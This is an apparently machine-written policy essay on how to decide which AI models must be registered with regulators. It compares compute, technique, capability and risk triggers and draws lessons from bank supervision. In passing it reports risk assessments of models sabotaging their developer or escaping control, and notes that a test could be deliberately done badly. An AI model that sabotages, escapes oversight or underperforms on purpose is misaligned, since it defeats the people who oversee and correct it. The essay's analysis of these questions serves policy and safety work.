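Developers of frontier models also assess their models' risks, in more detail than most employers or agencies do. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, which the law defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The risks include a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

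Developers that sign the EU's code of practice must do more. They must identify and analyse systemic risks, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must then decide whether those risks are acceptable, with a margin for error, and send the EU's AI Office a report justifying the decision. The report should also describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. It resembles a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants and railways, but they know far more about how those systems fail than about how AI models do.

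Outside reviewers have found the quality of such assessments very uneven. The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, asked independent experts to grade seven developers in its AI Safety Index of summer 2025. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for capabilities that pose large-scale risks, such as helping with biological or cyber attacks. The reviewers also noted that companies seldom explained how a test result related to the risk being assessed.

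In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report which concluded that the risk of its Claude Opus 4 model sabotaging the company's work or its users was very low but not completely negligible. The evaluator METR reviewed the report with access to material that Anthropic withheld from the public. It agreed with the conclusion but disputed parts of the reasoning. Anthropic chose to submit to this review, so the result is weak evidence about companies that have not.

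Reviewers can check a claim about what a model can do more easily than a claim that its remaining risk is acceptable. AISI could check OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for its Astra models because that rating is mainly about capability. A claim of acceptable risk also depends on how well the safeguards work, how many people will try to misuse the model and how much harm society should tolerate, and no test can settle the last question.

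No registry yet depends on these reports. New York, Illinois and the EU require a developer above their thresholds to file even if it considers its model harmless, and a provider that disputes the EU's classification has to convince the Commission. The reports therefore give officials evidence about models they already know of, and a report that understates a model's risk does not hide the model from them.

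### The best case for a risk trigger

A risk trigger can cover a simple system that does serious harm. Consider a statistical model that scores job applicants on 1,000 characteristics and learns from a million past applications, going through them 100 times. By the usual approximation, training takes about

6 × 10³ × 10⁶ × 10² = 6 × 10¹¹ operations

which a laptop can do in minutes. The EU's compute threshold for general-purpose models is more than ten trillion times higher, and the scoring model would do nothing remarkable in a capability test. But if several large employers use it, and it marks down people who took time off to raise children, thousands of them may struggle to find work. The EU's list covers it because of what employers use it for.

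Registration based on assessed risk also exempts capable systems with harmless uses. An excellent program for sorting holiday photographs does not belong in a register meant to protect people's rights, however advanced its design. A list of uses also stays current longer than a list of techniques or a compute threshold, because decisions about jobs, loans and asylum will matter just as much after developers replace today's methods. A company usually knows what a system is for before building it, so it could register early.

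The EU loses part of this advantage because its AI Act covers only systems that meet its definition of AI. If the Wells Fargo mortgage tool did only simple arithmetic, it would probably fall outside the Act, even though credit decisions are a listed use. A register based purely on potential harm would have to include ordinary software.

These strengths depend on lawmakers judging the uses in advance, as they did for most of the EU's list. An official can compare a product's advertised purpose with a list much more easily than with a standard such as "significant risk". The problems in all three systems come from the parts that leave the judgement to the organisation concerned: the EU's exemption, the American high-impact label and the New York test of how much a tool influences a decision.

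A list of intended uses also works poorly for identifying the risk of misuse. No developer markets a general-purpose model for breaking into hospital networks, so the purpose stated in the instructions will not reveal that risk. Officials would have to assess how people could misuse the model, which depends largely on its capabilities.

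## Applying the bank evidence to frontier models

AI developers resemble banks in the ways that matter most for honest reporting. A bank knows more about its borrowers and models than its supervisor does, and a developer knows more about a new model than anyone outside the company. Both can save money by staying out of a costly category. Both employ specialists who argue with the government's specialists, so disputes about ratings soon become technical, and the company's specialists usually have better information.

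*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that model risk management applies wherever an institution, financial or not, delegates important decisions to models and must itself bear the consequences of their errors. A developer may bear only a small part of the harm its model does, and this is where the comparison with banks is weakest.

The bank studies also observed companies that had a strong incentive to report low risk. German banks underestimated risk on loans where a low estimate reduced the capital they had to hold, but not on their other loans. A developer that only has to fill in a form gains little by misreporting, so the evidence is a better guide to AI rules that impose heavy duties than to a register that only lists models.

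### Where the comparison fails

Banks make thousands of loans, and enough of them go bad each year to show whether an estimate was realistic. Frontier AI offers much less to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American companies at the frontier at five to ten, and severe harm has been rare. Suppose developers release 50 frontier models and none causes a disaster. If every model had the same independent 5.8 percent chance of causing one, a clean record would still occur about one time in twenty:

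(1 − 0.058)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

A developer that puts the risk at 0.1 percent and a critic who puts it at 5 percent could both say the record fits their view. This is a serious problem for a trigger based on assessed risk, but it matters less for a capability trigger, because testers can repeat a hacking test without waiting for a real attack.

Economists also caught banks by comparing two banks' estimates for the same borrower. Usually only the developer assesses a frontier model in depth, so there is no second estimate to compare unless an outsider makes one. This may be changing in the United States. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

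Because there are few developers, officials can know every leading company and notice when one hasn't filed, which favours high compute thresholds and company-based triggers. But having few developers also makes the relative ratings that banks use almost worthless, since a developer with three models could rank them from low to high even if all three were dangerous.

Supervisors can also inspect banks on site and compare the banks' reports with their accounts. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts bank capital rules to AI and warns that capability has no equivalent of a balance sheet that has to add up. Training compute comes closest, since an inspector could compare a developer's figure with a data centre's records. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing compute rules rely on figures that developers report themselves. A technique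 trigger is harder to check, because officials would need the training data or the code.

Frontier models also change faster than bank models. Bank guidance largely assumes that a validated model remains stable between reviews, according to *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026). Many banks validate even their riskiest models only every two years, while Mehta measures AI's cycles in weeks to quarters. At that speed, fixed compute thresholds and benchmarks go out of date first. A list of dangerous uses lasts longer, although customers can put a general-purpose model to a new use the day they get it.

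The last difference is in who bears the harm when risk is underestimated. A bank that underestimates its risk loses some of its own money when loans go bad, and its lenders may start charging it more before that. Mehta points out that no market continually reprices an AI developer's risk in this way, and that no equivalent of a central bank could contain the damage afterwards. Banks don't bear all the harm they cause, as the Wells Fargo case shows. But if criminals use a stolen model to attack hospitals, nearly all the harm falls on people who have no connection with the developer.

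German banks understated their risk even with their own money at stake, so officials have less reason to trust a developer's assessment of its own risk. This weakens the case for a trigger based on that assessment the most, and the case for a compute trigger the least. To lower its compute count, a developer must usually train a weaker model, find a more efficient method or lie about a number that someone else can check.

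### Invented systems and four triggers

Six invented systems show how much depends on the choice of trigger:

- a general model, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and sold as an all-purpose assistant;
- a distilled model, trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations and very good at hacking;
- a virus model, trained with 3 × 10²³ operations on DNA and protein sequences and able to help design a dangerous virus;
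- a crop model, trained with the same number of operations on the genomes of food plants, and harmless;
- an internal model, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, which does AI research for its developer and never goes on sale;
- a benefits tool, which applies fixed rules about income and rent to decide who gets help with housing.

The technique trigger in the table covers models trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ operations. The compute trigger covers any model above 10²⁶ operations, counted from the start of training. The capability trigger covers models that pass an official test of dangerous ability in hacking, biology or AI research. Developers must run this test before using a model internally. The risk trigger covers any software put to a use that lawmakers have listed as sensitive, such as decisions about jobs and benefits.

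| System | Technique | Compute | Capability | Risk (listed use) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model | Missed | Listed | Listed | Missed |
| Distilled model | Missed | Missed | Listed, if anyone tests it | Missed |
| Virus model | Listed | Missed | Listed | Missed |
| Crop model | Wrongly listed | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Internal model | Missed | Listed | Listed | Missed |
| Benefits tool, in a registry of models | Left out | Left out | Left out | Wrongly listed |
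| Benefits tool, in a registry of uses | Missed | Missed | Missed | Listed |

The capability trigger has the best results, but it is also the hardest for officials to apply, because they have to build good tests and know that the distilled model exists. If a small company trains that model and never submits it, officials will miss it. The compute and technique triggers together cover three of the four dangerous models without any testing, but they also require one needless form for the crop model.

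More systems like the distilled model are likely. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites four ways to reach frontier capability while staying below a training-compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute when the model answers. It found no compute-based regime that imposes duties based on the compute a model uses after training.

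Whether the compute trigger covers the internal model depends on when it applies. If it applied only at public release, as McKernon and colleagues proposed, it would miss this model too.

For several systems, the right answer depends on what the registry lists. The benefits tool does not belong in a registry of frontier models, yet it may affect more families than any other system in the table. A registry of uses would not include the general model until, say, an employer used it to rank applicants, but the model might eventually have hundreds of entries. Lawmakers could cover the internal model by adding automated AI research to the list of uses.

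The entries in the risk column would be much less certain if developers judged the risk themselves. The maker of the distilled model could argue that its safeguards prevent misuse, and the maker of the internal model could argue that nobody outside the company can access it.

### What a filing is worth

Suppose a filing costs $20,000, half for the developer and half for the office that reads it. Suppose also that early knowledge of a dangerous model is worth $50 million on average, after allowing for cases in which officials know about the model but fail to prevent any harm. The filing is worthwhile if

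*p* × $50 million > $20,000

or if *p*, the chance that the model matters, is more than 1 in 2,500.

Registering a model above the compute threshold is worth $1 million if 1 in 50 such models matters, far more than it costs. If only 1 in 10,000 small general models matters, registering one is worth $5,000, which is less than it costs, so the registry should leave them out. They would be worth including if a one-page form cut the total cost of each entry to $2,000. Officials can therefore justify registering more models if they ask for less about each one.

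Now suppose lawmakers attach heavy duties to the same trigger. Independent tests, tighter security and delays cost the developer another $10 million per model. The duties also prevent more harm, so catching a dangerous model is now worth $250 million. The whole package is worthwhile only if *p* is more than about 4 percent, or 1 in 25. For models above the compute threshold, *p* is 1 in 50, which easily justifies a filing alone but is too low to justify the whole package.

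The duties also change the developer's incentives. Suppose officials discover 10 percent of hidden models and impose a $1 million fine, New York's maximum for a first violation.

| | Filing only | Filing and heavy duties |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by hiding the model | $10,000 | $10,010,000 |
| Expected fine (10% × $1 million) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Gain from hiding | −$90,000 | $9,910,000 |

Hiding a model costs a company more than it saves if registration requires only a bare filing. If registration also imposes heavy duties, a $1 million fine would be too small to deter hiding, even if officials discovered every hidden model. New York's limit for later violations, $3 million in the State Senate's text, would also be too small. McKernon and colleagues suggest fining developers a percentage of annual revenue. A 2 percent fine on a company with $5 billion in revenue would be $100 million.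 With a 10 percent chance of discovery, the expected fine would be $10 million, almost exactly what the company saves by hiding the model.

This leaves out reputation, and the many people who would refuse to break the law for money. It also treats hiding as equally easy under every trigger. A famous company can hardly conceal a training run that occupies a large data centre for months, but under a capability trigger it could avoid registration by running a weak test or none at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a trigger tied to dangerous properties would give developers a perverse incentive not to investigate them, at a time when the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about these models. Under a self-assessed risk trigger, the company could avoid registration just by writing a more optimistic assessment.

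The United States may be close to adopting the heavy version. Hashim and colleagues describe three federal bills under discussion in December 2026 that would let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require official approval before any release of an advanced model. A developer that fears a refusal may stand to lose a whole product, worth far more than the $10 million in the example.

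### A broad list with stricter tiers

The obvious response is to decide registration and duties separately, as banks do. A broad, simple test puts a model on the list, and a closer look at its risk determines the duties. Heim and Koessler would also allow some precautions as soon as a model crosses a compute threshold, provided the developer can drop them if later tests show they are unnecessary.

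The entry test can combine several simple conditions. Bommasani and colleagues cite a comparable rule in American air pollution law as a model for AI thresholds. Factories in named categories, such as chemical plants, need a permit if they could emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year, while other facilities need one only at 250 tons. Similarly, a lower compute threshold for biological models would cover the virus model, which the general threshold misses.

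Number of users is also a useful measure, but it suits tiers better because nobody knows it before release. Heim and Koessler suggest pairing it with compute to find the most widely used models. The EU's AI Act already counts at least 10,000 registered business users as a sign of high impact. A model could also move up a tier when its developer starts using far more compute per answer, which would partly fill the gap that *Beyond Training* identifies.

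Neither addition would cover the distilled model. Under one of the hybrids that Ball and Ramakrishnan consider, any developer that had trained at least one model above 10²⁶ operations would come under rules for everything it does, including its work on small models. A company that made both the general model and the distilled one would then have to report both. A start-up that distilled its model from someone else's would still not have to report it.

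### Decisions about single models

A regulator can deal with such exceptions if it has the power to add a model that does not meet the entry test and to exempt one that does. The European Commission has both powers.

The power to designate can be unstable, as US financial regulation shows. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators, can designate a company as important to the whole financial system, which subjects it to stricter supervision. Mehta reports that the council tightened its designation framework in 2023 and proposed partly reversing the change in 2026. A registry that relied mainly on designation could shrink or grow with each change of government, even if the models stayed the same.

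Regulators must also decide when a registered model no longer needs attention. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses one approach from American chemicals law. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies have made in the United States, and any substance not on it is legally "new" and faces extra controls. An AI law could similarly reserve its strictest duties for unfamiliar models and relax them once officials understood what a model could do. It would be hard to decide when officials understand a model well enough. It would be safer to reduce the duties but keep the model on the register, because people may find new ways to misuse an old model.

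### Ratings that developers cannot lower

If developers help set the tiers, they will have the same reason as banks to choose low ones. A minimum rating would limit what they can gain from this, as the output floor does for bank capital.

Mehta proposes a score that shows both the problem and a remedy. The score multiplies a model's training compute by its autonomy and by its reach. Autonomy and reach are fractions between 0 and 1, measured against the most autonomous and the most widely deployed systems in the industry. With some invented fractions, the general model and the internal model compare as follows:

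- general model: 3 × 10²⁶ × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶
- internal model: 2 × 10²⁶ × 0.9 × 0.01 = 1.8 × 10²⁴

The internal model scores 80 times lower, almost entirely because few people can use it. But its reach could grow very quickly if someone stole it or the company connected it to other systems. Mehta would therefore set a small minimum for the reach of any model above a certain capability. With a minimum of 0.1, the internal model's score rises to 1.8 × 10²⁵, an eighth of the general model's.

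The drawback is that a developer gets no credit for isolating its model beyond a certain point. Banks with very safe loans have the same complaint about the output floor.

Mehta also wants developers to report two scores, their own and one that follows a standard table. Auditors could use a large difference between the two to decide where to look. This is the same comparison that exposed the banks, with the table in place of the second bank. A simple rule could serve part of the same purpose by putting any model that shows dangerous ability on an official test in at least the middle tier, whatever its developer writes about safeguards. Officials can easily check such a minimum, as Britain's bank supervisor found.

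### When a model needs a new entry

Models change quickly, so a registry becomes inaccurate even if every first filing is honest. McKernon and colleagues would require a full new submission for a 20 percent increase in size, and also for a version that used 20 percent more compute or data than its family's best. Once good tests existed, a version that scored 20 percent higher on a dangerous ability, or crossed a set score, would need one too. They would also start a new family for any version released more than two years after the first registration, because better methods can make a much stronger model of the same size.

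The conditions about capability matter most. A test of size alone would have missed the step from DeepSeek's V3 to R1.

New York gives developers more discretion. A company must publish a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" frontier model, but under the New York State Senate's text, large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide what is substantial. Two companies could therefore make the same change to similar models and only one would report it. The state's new office has broad powers to make rules and could probably reduce such differences by publishing examples.

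The alternative is more frequent filing. The US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but McKernon and colleagues preferred two updates a year because they thought quarterly ones would create more work and provide little extra safety information. That judgement now looks wrong, given how quickly OpenAI's models gained hacking ability in 2026. Six-monthly updates are still adequate for addresses and contact details, but a jump in capability needs a separate notice.

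### Who can change the threshold

Most writers agree that someone must be able to update the entry test, but they differ on who that should be and what they should be allowed to change.

The rescinded American order of 2023 was the most flexible. It told the Commerce Department to define all the technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost condition, according to *Legal Considerations*. As computing became cheaper, that condition could have exempted powerful models regardless of the compute threshold the agency set. The European Commission can amend the EU's compute threshold and add benchmarks.

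Under California's current law, officials can only recommend changes to the definitions of frontier models and developers. The state's Department of Technology must review these definitions every year and send its recommendations to the legislature, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. It must prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can check and that tell developers early whether the law applies to them. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets the review as a precaution against scope creep, since more models will cross a fixed threshold every year. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's office must also recommend changes in annual reports from 2028.

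Changing the number may not be enough. Bommasani and colleagues want regulators to be able to replace the measure itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) takes the same position and gives pre-training compute as an example of a proxy that went wrong. The paper defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability benchmarks. This definition doesn't need amending as models improve, but someone has to choose the benchmarks, and a dangerous model is no longer covered once it is more than a year behind.

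*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests keeping compute as the trigger for registration and using capability tests to adjust the threshold. Compute is simple to apply, and tests cannot anticipate every danger. Suppose only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations could pass a certain hacking test when the law took effect. If models trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations pass it two years later, officials lower the threshold to that figure. Developers still know before training whether they must register, and a company that deliberately does badly on one test barely affects the threshold.

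The usual American process for changing a rule can take years, but agencies and Congress can shorten it. An agency can skip public comment or the waiting period if it has good cause. *Legal Considerations* notes that the Commerce Department waived the 30-day wait in October 2023 for a rule on selling advanced AI chips to China. Congress could also write a deadline for each update into the law.

### Objections

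Combined designs cost more to run than a threshold based on a single number. The government's share of the cost could be the larger one. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory reports of cyber incidents in the United States will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though that system covers far more companies than a frontier registry would. Laws based on how AI is used can also impose costs in unexpected places. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a Texas bill under which a company might have had to write an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. If every filing requires a team of lawyers, only large developers can easily afford it. Small companies need a short first form more than they need an exemption, since some of them may build dangerous models.

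Developers have good reasons to worry about regulators' discretion. Davis Wright Tremaine reports that when New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act, she complained that its broad obligations lacked "adequate specificity". A regulator with vague powers might give in to the industry's lobbying. It might also abuse its powers, and Mehta takes seriously the possibility that a government would use safety reports to watch companies' capabilities, or to punish developers that had fallen out of political favour. His remedies include strict limits on what officials may do with the data, a right to appeal to a court against designation, and an expiry date that forces legislators to renew the regime. An expiry date would also give opponents a regular chance to end it.

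American courts are another obstacle, because they no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*. *Legal Considerations* illustrates the change with a dispute about motors. In 2010 the Department of Energy decided that a "small electric motor" could have up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that a motor above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small, and in 2011 the court accepted the department's reading as reasonable. Today a court would choose the reading it found more convincing. An agency that stretched the words "frontier model" to cover a small distilled model could easily lose in court.

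Legislators can reduce this risk by explicitly giving the agency power to define the term and change both the measure and the number. They should also state the purpose of the registry, because the Supreme Court may become stricter about laws that delegate important decisions with little guidance.

The content of an entry can also raise a free speech problem. Bommasani and colleagues note that American courts are more likely to uphold compulsory disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial". A developer would find it hard to object to reporting its training compute or a test score, but would have a better case against having to state publicly that its model could cause a catastrophe. This is another reason to keep opinions about risk out of the entry test.

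Finally, a registry could make people feel safer than they are. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) reports that the Bank of England's review of the 2008 crisis partly blamed misplaced trust in complicated models that failed to allow for rare events. Scores and tiers for AI could mislead officials in the same way. Mehta concedes that his own measures are still estimates that need testing, and that a critic could say they resemble bank regulation only superficially, without the conditions that make it work.

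This objection is strongest against a registry that gives each model a single grade, because a minister who sees "tier 2" may stop reading there. An entry is harder to mistake for approval if it lists the tests, who ran them, how much computing power they allowed the model and which dangerous abilities nobody has tested.
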